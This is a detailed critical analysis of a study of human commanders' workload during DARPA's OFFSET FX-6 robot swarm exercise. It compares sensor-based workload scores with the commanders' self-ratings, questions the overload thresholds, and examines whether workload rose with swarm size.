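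The study gives average workload scores of 44.23 for Commander 1 and 49.56 for Commander 2, although the shift figures suggest that the second should be about 49.46. Commander 2 also had more overload estimates, 263 to Commander 1's 114, despite having less recorded time. At the training site alone, overload made up 0.7% of Commander 1's estimates (37) and 5.2% of Commander 2's (263). Six of Commander 1's nine and a half minutes of overload came from a single session in the hotel conference room, with 26 simulated vehicles and no real ones.

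Some of this gap probably reflects the harder conditions in Commander 2's shifts, and some may reflect physiological differences between the commanders. The researchers used the same neural networks for both, but Heard and colleagues point out that physiological signals differ between people and, in the same person, from day to day. A gap of five or six points between two people is therefore weak evidence that one found the job harder.

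### 16 November: launching for an audience

DARPA's guests watched the swarm from 10:00 until about 10:35. The CCAST team wanted to launch every working robot at once, 10 rovers and 81 drones, and to keep as many as possible moving during the visit. Commander 2 was in charge. In those 35 minutes, 74 different robots went out, many of them more than once.

Commander 2 loaded the mission plan at 10:00 and launched it within seconds. The plan contained eight tactics, each for a group of robots. So many robots set off together that many blocked one another. Commanders normally wait for the robots to resolve such blockages themselves. With an audience outside, Commander 2 began writing new tactics early to clear the jam and spread the swarm over the town. The first overload came within five minutes.

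The highest score in the study, 70.23, came at 10:07. Commander 2 was trying to find out which robots over the launch area were still stuck, and whether the drones flying home had finished their tasks or had been neutralized. Drones return and land in both cases, so the commander could not tell from their movement alone.

The number of active robots fell steeply as threats neutralized them. At about 10:15, a team member walked through the launch area to revive the drones while others changed batteries. Commander 2 used the pause to queue new orders, and the workload score rose again between 10:17 and 10:19. Fourteen tactics went out over the next minute or so, and their larger groups of robots caused more blockages. The score moved in and out of overload until 10:25. Just before 10:35, Commander 2 issued a single tactic meant for nearly sixty robots.

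During the visitors' 35-minute stay, 70 of 432 estimates (16.2%) were in overload, and the score averaged 54.85. During the rest of the shift, 57 of 1,216 estimates (4.7%) were in overload, and the score averaged 48.92.

The longest period of overload in the shift nevertheless came after the guests had left. From 10:43 to 10:46, the score stayed above 60 for 3 minutes 35 seconds while Commander 2 worked out how many robots were active, how many were neutralized and which drones needed new batteries. This period accounted for about three-quarters of the overload after 10:35. Launching groups of seven drones at about 10:54 led to another half minute of overload. Between 11:19 and 11:22, while Commander 2 sent out rovers in groups of one to four, only four estimates reached the overload range.

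Commander 2 may not have been overloaded at 10:43. The physical workload estimate for that minute was 62.8 out of 100, but Adams and colleagues say the commander was not active enough to justify that figure. Each point of physical workload adds about a fifth of a point to the overall score. If the physical estimate had been 23, as it was eight minutes later, the overall score would have been about 52 instead of 60.6.

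The researchers attribute the high physical estimates to stress early in the shift and to stress and fatigue together later. Their figures don't fit this explanation very well. Commander 2 reported the same high stress at 10:00, 10:12 and 10:20, but the physical estimate went from 61 to 18 to 52. The next day the estimate reached 62 before any robot had flown, when Commander 2 rated stress at only 2 out of 7.

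One of the researchers' examples, a high physical estimate at 11:20, looks like a copying error. The cognitive, speech and physical estimates printed for 11:20 are identical to those for 10:20, including the standard deviations, and they do not add up to the overall score for 11:20.

The physical estimate sometimes jumped by about forty points for unknown reasons, which adds about eight points to the overall score. The fixed visual value could cause an error of similar size in the opposite direction. The true duration of overload could therefore be longer or shorter than the published half hour.

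### 17 November: wind and a failing radio network

Commander 2 was also in charge at midday on 17 November, in strong, gusty wind. The team had prepared 118 real robots but had never flown its drones in such wind, so it decided to begin with a test flight of two.

The test flight had to wait until 12:38. The private LTE network failed repeatedly during the first hour and a half, and each time the team restarted it, they also had to restart the dispatcher and all the robots. When Commander 2 wrote the order for the test flight at 12:37, the software that runs the headset display crashed. The order went out a minute later and the two drones took off, but the order's symbol did not appear on the sand table. Commander 2 fixed the display right away, and the workload score reached overload at 12:40.

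The network problems continued, and at 12:45 the team restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. Commander 2 wrote orders for particular vehicles and tried to send them, but faults repeatedly interfered. The longest overload spell in the study lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, between 12:44 and 12:48. The score averaged 65.16 and peaked at 69.59.

The cognitive estimate was in overload throughout this period, and the speech estimate was in overload for much of it. The evidence of overload is therefore more convincing than at 10:43 the day before, when it depended on a doubtful physical estimate. By 12:50, the score had fallen to 44.

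At 12:56, the team increased the number of simulated vehicles to 125. Commander 2 loaded the mission plan, checked that it would not launch any of the real drones outside, and released it in three parts, one each for the west, east and centre of the town. The simulated vehicles then failed to report any tags, so the team shut everything down and started again.

The plan worked on the second attempt, at 13:08. Commander 2 added several new orders between 13:10 and 13:18, and more than 100 simulated vehicles had tasks at once. The score rose but generally stayed in the normal range, with readings of 51 at 13:10 and 50 at 13:20. It had been much higher earlier, with thirty vehicles, when the system was faulty.

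The team brought back the real robots at 13:30, using 81 alongside 30 simulated ones. Commander 2 launched the plan at 13:31, but the interface was not receiving the robots' positions. Almost immediately, the 3DR Solos, an older and cheaper type of drone, began falling out of the sky. The team's main hypothesis is that the wind tilted them past a set limit, after which they stopped correcting their balance.

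Team members were asking Commander 2 to bring the remaining Solos home, which was impossible until the position data returned. Commander 2 restored the data by changing a communication port and began recalling the drones at 13:37. The cognitive, speech and physical estimates all rose during this episode. The score reached the overload range again at 13:46, when Commander 2 was talking to the team leader while checking on several rovers that were not responding as expected.

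### What preceded the peaks

The score often rose while a commander was writing an order and fell after the order went out. Adams makes the same observation in the Oregon State University interview. She adds that launching a mission plan hardly changes workload, because the commander only presses a button.

A commander launches a plan by pressing a button, but the robots it sends out can create work a few minutes later. On 16 November, a plan sent up so many robots at once that Commander 2 was soon in overload trying to separate them. The next day, the same commander launched plans for simulated vehicles, which cannot block one another, and the workload score stayed near 50. Blockages plausibly explain much of the difference, although the two occasions also differed in other ways, including the audience.

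Some of the worst overload involved no new orders. At 10:07 and 10:43 on 16 November, Commander 2 was trying to find out which robots could still act. On 17 November, much of the overload came from crashes, missing symbols and repeated radio network failures. Little of this work was watching the swarm carry out its tasks, and a more reliable system would have removed much of it.

Adams and colleagues identified these causes by comparing plots of the score with the system's logs and the experimenter's notes. They did not test statistically whether peaks follow order-writing or blockages more often than chance. A commander is nearly always doing something, so it is easy to find a cause for a peak after seeing it. Similar activity occurred without overload, as when Commander 2 issued a series of orders to simulated vehicles after 13:10 on 17 November.

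The researchers published minute-by-minute accounts for only three shifts, one of which had no overload. The other two contain 203 of the 377 overload estimates. The remaining 174, including the 72 from the hotel session with 26 simulated vehicles, have no comparable account.

Even so, the peaks can help engineers decide what to fix. *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000), an Army Research Laboratory report, describes designers using graphs of predicted workload this way. They find a peak, see which tasks were under way, and automate a task, simplify it or give it to someone else. For CCAST, the peaks at 10:07 and 10:43 suggest a need for a clearer running count of neutralized robots and flat batteries. The long spell of high workload on 17 November is a reason to have someone other than the commander deal with technical faults.

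### Why averages conceal short peaks

The average scores for these two shifts were 50.48 and 50.25, in the middle of the normal range. A two-hour average includes long stretches of waiting as well as very busy minutes, so a four-minute peak barely changes it.

Mitchell and Samms, in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*, give an example from their work on tank crews at the Army Research Laboratory. A tank driver's modeled workload might reach 200 on the move and drop to 31 when the tank is stationary and the driver is scanning for threats. The mission average of 115.5 describes neither situation, so they divide a mission into segments in which the crew have different goals and analyse each one separately. Splitting the 16 November shift at 10:35 in a similar way reveals a period when the overload rate was more than three times that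 of the rest of the shift.

A related weakness is that the percentage of time in overload depends on how much waiting the researchers recorded. If repairing the radio network on 17 November had taken another quiet hour, the percentage would have been lower, even though the difficult parts of Commander 2's job would have been just as hard.

The overload spell of 3 minutes 35 seconds on 16 November lasted a substantial part of a drone's flight on a single battery. The FX-6 networks came from laboratory software that Heard and colleagues designed to take over some of a participant's tasks after three overload estimates in a row, or about fifteen seconds. They chose three so that the automation would not switch on and off with every estimate. Under that rule, the software would have taken over tasks during all four of the overload spells whose length the FX-6 study reports.

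### Why 60 is not a breaking point

Mitchell and Samms report that researchers have not agreed on a general "redline", the point at which workload becomes too high for acceptable performance. The Army Research Laboratory used an overall limit of 60 in a 2003 project and 40 in a 2005 one. Its modellers found a single limit hard to defend to engineers because workload varies so much between crew members and between parts of a mission.

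They now set a separate limit for each person and segment, using a model of the existing vehicle as the baseline. If a new design raises workload above that baseline, they check whether better performance makes up for it. The FX-6 study had no such baseline.

The tank model also suggests that the limit of 60 in IMPRINT Pro applies to a plain total, not a percentage. Mitchell and Samms used the same family of software, and a score of 200 would be impossible if the overall figure were a percentage. On that reading, the limit is about 85 on the FX-6 scale, and the commanders were never in overload.

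A plain total of 40 would be about 57 on the FX-6 scale. If that were the threshold and the scores followed a bell curve, the share of the visitors' 35 minutes counted as overload would rise from 16% to about a third. These conversions are rough because different versions of the software combine tasks differently, but they show how much the amount of overload depends on the chosen threshold.

Performance does not necessarily fall when a workload score crosses the limit. Mitchell explains that people often keep up their performance as workload rises by changing how they work, and that physiological signs of high workload sometimes do not match performance. A busy person might postpone or ignore a task, or do two tasks in turn instead of together. These strategies can have drawbacks. A commander who ignores a stalled rover, for example, has less to do but may leave a street unsearched. Heard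 and colleagues add that an overloaded person can perform well for a time and decline later.

Mitchell therefore advises designers to check signs of high workload against measures of performance. FX-6 had no such measure, so it is unknown whether Commander 2 made more mistakes between 10:43 and 10:46 than in the calmer minutes that followed.

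## What the commanders said about their own workload

The commanders' own ratings are the only other measure of workload from FX-6. At each ten-minute check, the experimenter asked the commander to rate the five components of workload, plus stress and fatigue, from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). Adams and colleagues had agreed the meaning of each term with the commanders beforehand, so the experimenter soon needed to say only the commander's name and "cognitive" to get a rating. In the Oregon State University interview, Adams says that she had collected such ratings at earlier exercises too, but the sensors were new.

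### From a spoken number to a score

Adams and colleagues converted each rating to a scale from 1 to 100. The published values follow a simple formula:

converted rating = 1 + 16.5 × (rating − 1)

A rating of 2 therefore becomes 17.5 (rounded to 18 in the study), a 3 becomes 34, a 4 becomes 50.5 and a 7 becomes 100.

After the exercise, each commander divided 100 points among the five components by how much each had affected their workload. Commander 1 gave the most to vision, and Commander 2 gave the most to thinking. The table shows both sets of weights and how Commander 2's weights produce the overall self-rating for 10:00 on 16 November, seconds before the launch for DARPA's visitors.

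| Component | Commander 1's weight | Commander 2's weight | Commander 2's rating | Converted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 25% | 40% | 3 | 34 | 13.6 |
| Speech | 20% | 15% | 3 | 34 | 5.1 |
| Auditory | 15% | 10% | 3 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Visual | 35% | 20% | 3 | 34 | 6.8 |
| Physical | 5% | 15% | 2 | 18 | 2.7 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | | | **31.6** |

The choice of weights makes little difference to the overall score, because a commander's five ratings were usually close together. Commander 1's highest published self-rating is 55.5, at 15:00 on 18 November. With Commander 2's weights, the same five answers would give 51.3.

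The study sets no overload limit for self-ratings. The limit of 60 applies to the sensor-based score, and there is no evidence that a self-rating of 60 means the same thing.

### Workload, stress and fatigue by shift

Self-rated workload averaged 33 over the twelve shifts, compared with about 47 for the sensor-based score. The table gives the averages for each shift, rounded to whole numbers.

| Shift | Commander | Self-rated workload | Sensor-based score | Stress | Fatigue |
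|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 (hotel) | 1 | 28 | 45 | 47 | 34 |
| 11 November, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 22 | 52 | 18 | 18 |
| 11 November, 16:30 (hotel) | 2 | 28 | 48 | 15 | 24 |
| 11 November, 18:00 (hotel) | 1 | 32 | 44 | 31 | 51 |
| 12 November, 08:30 | 2 | 37 | 49 | 27 | 52 |
| 13 November, 14:30 | 1 | 35 | 44 | 42 | 42 |
| 14 November, 08:00 | 1 | 37 | 43 | 32 | 52 |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 2 | 44 | 50 | 63 | 45 |
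| 17 November, 12:00 | 2 | 33 | 50 | 27 | 43 |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 1 | 27 | 42 | 22 | 32 |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 2 | 29 | 48 | 18 | 39 |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders) | 1 | 38 | 42 | 42 | 35 |

Commanders rated their workload and stress highest on visitors' day. Commander 2 rated stress at 7 out of 7 about fifteen minutes before the launch, at 6 until 10:20 and at 4 by 10:43, after the visitors had left. The next day, the radio network was failing and drones were falling out of the sky, but the same commander never rated stress above 3, so the audience seems to have been more stressful than the failures. The second-highest average stress rating came from a hotel session with no real robots.

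Commander 2's fatigue rose from 2 to 5 out of 7 during each of the two-hour shifts on 16 and 17 November. Average fatigue was highest in the two longest shifts, on the mornings of 12 and 14 November. Commander 2 said afterwards that the tiredness in shifts of more than three hours was physical, and that sitting down would have relieved it without much effect on performance. Both commanders preferred to stand.

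Factors other than shift length also contributed to fatigue. On 11 November, Commander 1's fatigue rose from 2 in the 15:00 session to 4 in the 18:00 session, although each session lasted only about an hour. The team worked seven days a week and spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the training site, often with more work in the evening. Its base was a large tent with no heating or drinking water. The off-shift commander often helped carry out the robots and set them up.

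Adams and colleagues' overall averages for stress and fatigue do not match their figures for individual shifts. They also write that Commander 2 was more tired than Commander 1, but report a lower average fatigue for Commander 2 (36.3, against 40.4). The shift figures average about 41 for Commander 2 and 38 for Commander 1, a very small difference.

### Where the ratings and the estimates disagree

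The 14-point gap between the two averages matters because the two measures did not rise and fall together. Across the twelve shifts, the correlation between the averages in the table is about −0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The 15:00 hotel session has the highest sensor-based average in the study and the lowest self-rating.

The study also pairs individual ratings from three shifts with the sensor-based score for the same minute. The correlation is about −0.6 on 16 November, 0.5 on the 17th and 0.1 on the 18th. Each shift has only ten to thirteen pairs, so these figures are rough, but they give little reason to think the ratings and the sensor-based score measure the same thing.

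Part of the gap in the averages comes from the sensor-based score's use of a fixed value for visual workload. That value is equivalent to about 69 out of 100 on the laboratory model's visual scale. The commanders' own visual ratings averaged about 34, and never went above 67 in the three shifts with published details. If the algorithm had used a visual value of 34, its scores would have been about ten points lower, which would remove most of the 14-point gap. This calculation assumes that a rating of 34 corresponds to about a third of the model's scale, which nobody has established.

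The two measures moved differently, which a constant cannot explain. Adams and colleagues mainly attribute this to stress affecting the physical estimate. At 10:00 on 16 November, that estimate was 61 out of 100, while Commander 2 rated physical workload at 18 and stress at 83.5. Timing may also have contributed, because Commander 2 gave the ratings just before the launch, while the estimate is an average for the whole minute, including the launch.

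In the hotel session at 15:00, the workload score was in overload for six minutes, but Commander 1 rated both stress and physical workload at 2 out of 7 throughout, so stress doesn't explain the overload. The speech value was fixed in that session and the noise values were random, so the peaks must have come largely from the chest strap readings. Commander 1 often walked around the room while commanding, which could have raised the heart rate without making the job harder. But the published averages suggest that the commander gave only three sets of ratings during the session, so a difficult few minutes could have fallen between them.

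The two measures also weight the components differently. A ten-point rise in physical workload adds about two points to the sensor-based score but only half a point to Commander 1's self-rating. Speech counts for 20% of Commander 1's self-rating but only about 6% of the sensor-based scale.

### Coarse ratings and a missed one

A seven-point scale cannot register small changes. On 16 November, Commander 2 rated cognitive workload at 4 eleven times in a row, from 10:12 to 11:50, while the cognitive estimate ranged from 38 to 58. Adams and colleagues write that the estimates "loosely track" the ratings in this shift, but there is almost nothing to track while the rating stays at 4. When the rating rose to 5 at 11:55, the estimate was 39, close to its lowest value of the shift.

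Ten minutes is also long compared with the peaks. Only one of the 33 published pairs falls in a minute when the sensor-based score averaged more than 60. That was at 10:43 on 16 November, during the second-longest spell of overload in the study. Commander 2's self-rating then was 39, the second-lowest of the shift.

The team was distracted and missed the rating due at 12:40 the next day, which would have been another useful comparison because the score had just reached overload. The next rating came at 12:50, so there is no self-rating for the longest overload spell, between 12:44 and 12:48. No rating was due between 13:30 and 13:40 either, when Commander 2 could not recall the falling drones. Commanders are more likely to miss a question when they are busy, so the average self-rating is probably a little too low.

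A rating can also depend on what the person was doing just before. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. For a swarm of a given size, ratings tended to be the same or higher if the previous swarm had been slightly larger, and the same or lower if it was slightly smaller. Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy. When the size changed by eight or more drones, the effect on ratings mostly disappeared.

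The largest of these swarms had 24 drones, and nobody was commanding them, so the size of the effect at FX-6 is unknown. But the number of active robots there could rise and fall sharply within minutes, so a workload rating of 4 given after a frantic 15 minutes may not mean the same as one given after a long wait for batteries.

### Which measure to believe

Such disagreement is common. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, review studies in which self-ratings, bodily signals and task performance gave conflicting results. In one experiment, self-ratings and the readings from five kinds of physiological sensor were largely independent of one another. They accept that each method has faults, but doubt that better instruments would make them all agree. They think the methods probably measure several distinct things that researchers have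 given the same name.

Matthews and colleagues suggest that the change from resting heart rate may indicate mental workload better than the raw rate. People also differ in which signals respond to a harder task, and this complicates a study of two people. In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) warn practitioners to be careful about combining measures that may not agree for an individual operator.

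Ratings have a different weakness. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock argue that people who rate their workload are making a judgement about themselves, which their emotions and motives can influence. A high rating might mean "I am working hard", "I am struggling" or "this is unfair". Bias is a particular concern when the person has a stake in the result, as both commanders did. They had spent four years on CCAST and gave their ratings aloud to a colleague at the same table.

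These arguments don't show that either measure is better in general. Matthews and colleagues advise researchers to decide what they need a measure for and then show that it predicts the outcome they care about. Researchers can't show this for either measure here because they have no performance score from FX-6.

Self-ratings of workload might not have predicted failure very well anyway. Matthews and colleagues list ten comparisons from laboratory tasks, including simulated driving and surveillance with a ground robot. People who reported higher workload performed significantly worse in only four of the ten. Their ratings of their own performance matched how they actually did in seven. The FX-6 commanders rated their stress and fatigue every ten minutes but were never asked how well they thought they were doing.

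The ratings are still useful for things the sensors could not measure. At 15:00 on 18 November, Commander 1's headset display began to stutter. The commander rated visual workload at 5 out of 7, and overall self-rated workload rose to its highest published value. The sensor-based score was an ordinary 43.6, partly because it used the same visual workload value whether or not the display stuttered.

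### What the commanders remembered

After the exercise, Adams and colleagues asked both commanders whether overload had ever left them unable to sustain their effort or performance. Commander 2 did not recall reaching that point. Commander 1 described feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher's automatic choice of robots could not be trusted and the commander had to name the robots for every order.

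In one early shift that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the dispatcher assigned both kinds to the same orders. Someone told Commander 1 to pick out the simulated drones in the launch area and launch only those. Launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety spotters outside. Adams and colleagues cite the 13 November shift as an example of this situation. The average self-rating for that shift was only 35, and the sensors indicated about two minutes of overload. From those figures, one would not expect the commander to later remember the work as being at the limit.

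Commander 1's other example was a radio network so slow that the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute old. "We were flying blind," the commander said, but the team kept giving orders.

In the Oregon State University interview, Adams says the commanders told her they had never felt unable to continue. This is compatible with Commander 1's account, since a person can keep going while doing the job badly, but it omits the more informative half of the answer.

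Both commanders said choosing robots one by one increased their workload. One called it "not only tedious, but error prone", because it meant checking robot after robot to find enough for a single building survey. While doing this, the commanders could not attend to the wider mission.

Placing waypoints precisely was another burden. Commander 1 sometimes had to place one within two feet of where a tag was expected to be, while allowing for errors in the tag's position, the robot's GPS and the mapped edges of obstacles. The route planner might then discard points that were too close together, or send a rover around the whole town. Commander 2 had similar trouble nudging rovers close enough to neutralize a threat without losing them to it.

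Conversation was harder to avoid. One commander complained about a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new orders. The other did not think talking itself added much work, but disliked having to turn their attention away from the virtual town, work out what the person wanted and then refocus.

Commander 1 found mission plans easy to run but nerve-racking to start, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. Commander 2's ratings at 10:00 on visitors' day fit this description. He or she rated stress at 6 out of 7 and gave the lowest workload rating of the shift.

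The commanders disagreed about the workload in the final shift, when they ran the swarm together. Commander 1 said that sharing the town had lowered it, because each could trust the other to look after one side. Commander 2 said that sharing had raised the workload, because the room was noisier and it was sometimes hard to tell which of them had caused something near the boundary. The low scores for that shift come from Commander 1.

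The commanders' recollections also differed from their ratings at times. Commander 2's average self-rating fell from 44 on visitors' day to 33 and then 29 in the next two shifts. In the debrief, though, the commander thought that stress had fallen but workload had not changed much, because the team kept adding vehicles and capabilities. That recollection is closer to the sensor readings, which averaged 50, 50 and 48.

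Both commanders had helped build the system, which gave them a reason to say it was manageable. Their complaints are therefore more convincing than their reassurances, particularly where both independently named the same problem. They also had knowledge that an ordinary user would lack. For example, Commander 1 could guess why a rover had set off in the wrong direction because he or she knew roughly how the route planner worked.

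## Did workload rise with the number of robots?

Commander 2 thought that workload had stayed high after the visitors' day partly because the team kept adding vehicles. If so, a swarm of 120 should have been harder to command than a swarm of 30. Adams and colleagues do not make this comparison, but they publish enough figures for a rough check. The sensor-based workload score hardly changed with swarm size, but the commanders' own ratings rose with it.

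### What "100 robots" counts

The size of the swarm depends on whether you count robots in the team's stock, powered on in the launch area, assigned a task, or carrying one out. CCAST never had 250 real vehicles, although Oregon State University wrote, when announcing the results, that researchers had deployed swarms of up to 250. Brown and Adams (2023) explain in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that the team meant to bring at least 250 to FX-6 but had only 183.

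On 16 November, the team had 91 of those robots ready and deployed 74 during the visitors' stay. It then added 30 simulated vehicles, and Commander 2 deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated. Both deployment figures are running totals, so fewer vehicles were active at any one moment.

A robot with a task may not move. In the final shift, Commander 2 ordered five drones to a fortified target and only one took off. Adams and colleagues therefore plot "tasked" and "active" real robots separately. Simulated vehicles always carry out their orders, so their two counts are the same. Network failures can also distort the counts, because a robot that loses contact disappears from the logs. For example, robots launched at 13:31 on 17 November do not appear in the logs until 13:36.

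The number of active robots is a poor guide to the commander's workload. A neutralized robot drops out of the count at once, but the commander still has to work out what happened to it. The highest workload score in the study came while threats were rapidly reducing the number of active robots.

No shift with workload data clearly shows one person commanding 100 real robots. Commander 1 came closest, with 93 on 14 November. The team laid out 118 robots on 17 November but never launched more than 81 of them, and the 100 or more vehicles that had tasks at once that day were all simulated. The swarm of 140 had two commanders.

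### Counts and workload, shift by shift

The table combines the vehicle counts from Adams and colleagues' appendix with their workload results. The counts come from the briefing before each shift, so they show how many robots the team planned to use. Arrows mark changes during a shift. Each commander's shifts are listed roughly from the smallest swarm to the largest, with Commander 2's most variable shift last.

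| Commander | Shift | Real | Simulated | Average score | Time in overload | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 November, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 51.9 | 9.5% | 22 |
| 1 | 17 November, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 41.7 | 0% | 27 |
| 1 | 11 November, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 45.3 | 0.9% | 28 |
| 1 | 11 November, 18:00 | 0 | 17 → 93 | 44.2 | 0% | 32 |
| 1 | 13 November, 14:30 | 74 | 20 | 44.4 | 2.2% | 35 |
| 1 | 14 November, 08:00 | 93 → 0 | 118 → 80 | 43.1 | 0.5% | 37 |
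| 1 (shared) | 18 November, 13:30 | 140 | 50 | 42.2 | 0% | 38 |
| 2 | 11 November, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 47.7 | 0% | 28 |
| 2 | 18 November, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 48.4 | 2.3% | 29 |
| 2 | 12 November, 08:30 | 55 | 25 | 48.7 | 3.3% | 37 |
| 2 | 16 November, 10:00 | 91 | 0 → 30 | 50.5 | 7.7% | 44 |
| 2 | 17 November, 12:00 | 118 → 0 → 0 → 81 | 0 → 30 → 125 → 30 | 50.3 | 6.1% | 33 |

The counts contain some mistakes. The 8 rovers and 78 drones listed for 14 November add up to 86, not 93, and the 10 rovers and 44 drones for 12 November add up to 54, not 55. Adams and colleagues also give the largest number of simulated vehicles at FX-6 as 100 in one place and 125 in another.

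These slips are mostly harmless, but the count of simulated vehicles for 14 November could matter. The appendix lists it as "118/80". If the slash marks a change of fleet, as it does for other shifts, Commander 1 began with 211 vehicles. That would be the largest swarm anyone in the study commanded alone, and the workload score was in overload only 0.5% of the time. The shift could be some of the best evidence for the study's claim, but Adams and colleagues publish no detailed account of it, so it is unclear how many of the 211 vehicles did anything.

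#### The sensor-based score

Commander 2's average workload score rose only 2.8 points, from 47.7 with 26 vehicles to 50.5 with 121. Within a single shift, the score typically varied by about six points either side of its average.

Even this small rise depends heavily on DARPA's visitors. After they left on 16 November, the swarm grew from 91 vehicles to 121, but the average score fell by about six points. That put it within half a point of the average for the shift with 27 vehicles.

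Commander 1's workload scores did not rise with the number of robots. The highest average and the most overload came with 26 simulated vehicles in the hotel. With 31 real robots on 17 November, the average was ten points lower. That gap, between two swarms of almost the same size, is far larger than the gap between Commander 2's smallest and largest swarms.

#### The commanders' ratings

Self-rated workload rose much more clearly with swarm size. Each commander had four solo shifts in which the number of vehicles was fairly steady, and across those shifts both commanders' average ratings rose with every increase in swarm size. Commander 1's average went from 22 with 26 vehicles to 35 with 94, and Commander 2's went from 28 with 26 vehicles to 44 with 121.

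The average rating of 33 for Commander 2's midday shift on 17 November looks like an exception, but the size of the swarm changed several times during that shift. Ratings averaged 24 before 13:00, when network failures kept almost every robot on the ground, and 38 from 13:00 onwards, when more than 100 vehicles were available most of the time.

The increase was modest. On the original scale from 1 to 7, Commander 1's average rose from about 2.3 to 3.1 and Commander 2's from about 2.6 to 3.6. An additional hundred robots was associated with an increase of roughly one point, and both averages stayed below the scale's midpoint.

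Four averages would fall in order of swarm size by chance once in 24 tries, so finding this order for both commanders suggests that workload rose with the number of robots. It does not prove it, particularly since nobody planned the comparison in advance. The commanders knew how many robots they had and may have expected a larger swarm to be harder. Commander 1's lowest average also seems to rest on only three sets of ratings.

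A larger swarm gives the commander more to look at, but the sensor-based score used a fixed value for visual workload, so it could not reflect this. The commanders' visual ratings rose over the same sets of shifts, from 23 to 42 for Commander 1 and from 18 to 42 for Commander 2. Their cognitive ratings also rose, so vision is probably only part of the explanation.

The nearly flat sensor-based scores are therefore weak evidence that the number of robots does not affect workload. The ratings are better evidence that it has some effect, but they come from shifts that also differed in many other ways.

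### What else changed between shifts

The 16 November shift had the most demanding audience but some of the best working conditions. Gusts reached 14 miles an hour that day, compared with 28 the next. Brown and Adams chose this shift for their analysis partly because the LTE network had no outages. The visitors, the pace of the launches or the size of the swarm could explain the shift's high workload. The mild weather and working network would have reduced it.

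Practice, by contrast, lowered workload. Commander 1's average scores at the site fell over the three solo shifts, from 44.4 on 13 November to 43.1 on the 14th and 41.7 on the 17th. The commander said the work got easier after the visitors' day because there was less pressure and the team had added tools that made orders simpler to write. The smallest real swarms came after that day, so their low ratings may partly reflect relief and experience. Practice can't be the whole explanation, though, because Commander 1's rating rose again to 38 in the final shift.

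The counts for the small swarms, 27 and 31, include only CCAST's own vehicles, so they understate how many robots the interface displayed. From the afternoon of 17 November, the RISE team's robots operated in the same town and also appeared on CCAST's interface. Commander 2 remembered largely ignoring them because the teams had separate areas, but Commander 1 said that the extra data made the interface slower to respond.

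Missing sensors make Commander 2's scores harder to compare. The microphone recorded speech in the shifts with 27 and 121 vehicles, but the researchers used a fixed speech value for the shifts with 26 and 80. That value adds about three points to the score, as much as the difference between the scores for the smallest and largest swarms.

Shift length also matters, because long shifts tend to include more battery changes and waiting, which lower the average score and the share of time in overload. Commander 1's shift on 14 November was by far the longest with usable data, at just over three hours. The hotel sessions lasted about an hour and had no real robots that could crash or run out of battery.

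A statistical adjustment can't separate these influences because there are seven shifts for one commander and five for the other, about as many as there are plausible explanations.

The ratings that Adams collected at earlier exercises appear to be unpublished. They might help show whether workload rose with swarm size, because Commander 1 served at every one of those exercises as the swarms grew. However, the site, the mission and the interface also changed each time. Prabhakar and colleagues tested their tablet interface at FX-3 and planned to measure the cognitive load of someone managing a swarm while doing another task, but they had no results yet.

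### Two commanders and 190 vehicles

The largest swarm in the study operated on the afternoon of 18 November, in the last shift. DARPA wanted the two teams to deploy their largest combined swarm. CCAST put 30 rovers and 110 drones in the launch area and later added 50 simulated vehicles. RISE had another 181 robots. CCAST took the half of the town nearest its command building. Commander 1 took the western part of this half and Commander 2 took the eastern part.

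The two commanders worked at separate stations in the same room. They could talk, but neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. Commander 2 was responsible for the mission plan. The researchers measured only Commander 1's workload.

The shift began half an hour late, at 14:00, when Commander 2 launched a plan meant to spread the rovers around CCAST's area. The commanders immediately began stopping the rovers' survey orders and writing their own. By 14:11 they had also sent orders to drones, but some of the drones never took off. Commander 1's workload score rose to about 52 and stayed fairly high until 14:19 while the team looked for the cause.

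Commander 2 launched the plan again at 14:21, and some robots blocked one another. At about 14:35, both commanders lost contact with the swarm because of a fault in part of the radio network. The team restarted the robots at 14:42 and again ten minutes later.

The commanders switched to simulated vehicles at 14:50. Real robots were coming back into contact in the launch area, so the commanders had to select simulated ones individually and avoid launching a real one by mistake. Commander 1's score was again about 52. Both commanders later said that selecting vehicles this way was stressful.

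They returned to the real robots at about 15:17. Commander 2 tried to neutralize the fortified target, which required several robots to act at once, while Commander 1 sent drones to survey nearby buildings. Both were now giving orders in the eastern area and had to coordinate aloud. Commander 1's score rose during this last stage but never reached 60.

Over the whole shift, the two commanders deployed 110 different vehicles. The logs did not record which commander issued each order, so nobody knows how many vehicles Commander 1 was responsible for. An even split would be 55 each. Logging faults also caused the count of tasked vehicles to rise with each new order and never fall.

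The absence of overload is therefore weak evidence about whether one person could command 190 vehicles, or even 110. Commander 1 had a partner who ran the mission plan, and neither could reach the robots for part of the shift. There are no measurements for Commander 2, who found the shared shift harder. Adams and colleagues suggest that the second commander and the division of the town reduced Commander 1's workload.

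They also call Commander 1's average for this shift that commander's lowest at the site, but their table gives 42.2 for this shift and 41.7 for the previous afternoon, when Commander 1 worked alone with 31 robots. The two averages are too close to show whether sharing command of a large swarm is easier than commanding a small one.

### How extra robots can create extra work

More robots in the same space can get in one another's way. Brown and Adams studied this problem because DARPA had deliberately limited the size of the launch area. CCAST's robots are mostly less than half a metre across, but their GPS positions can be wrong by up to five metres, so the team wanted to keep them well apart. Before FX-6, the team planned for 240 vehicles, but with its safety distances only 206 would fit in the area it expected to have.

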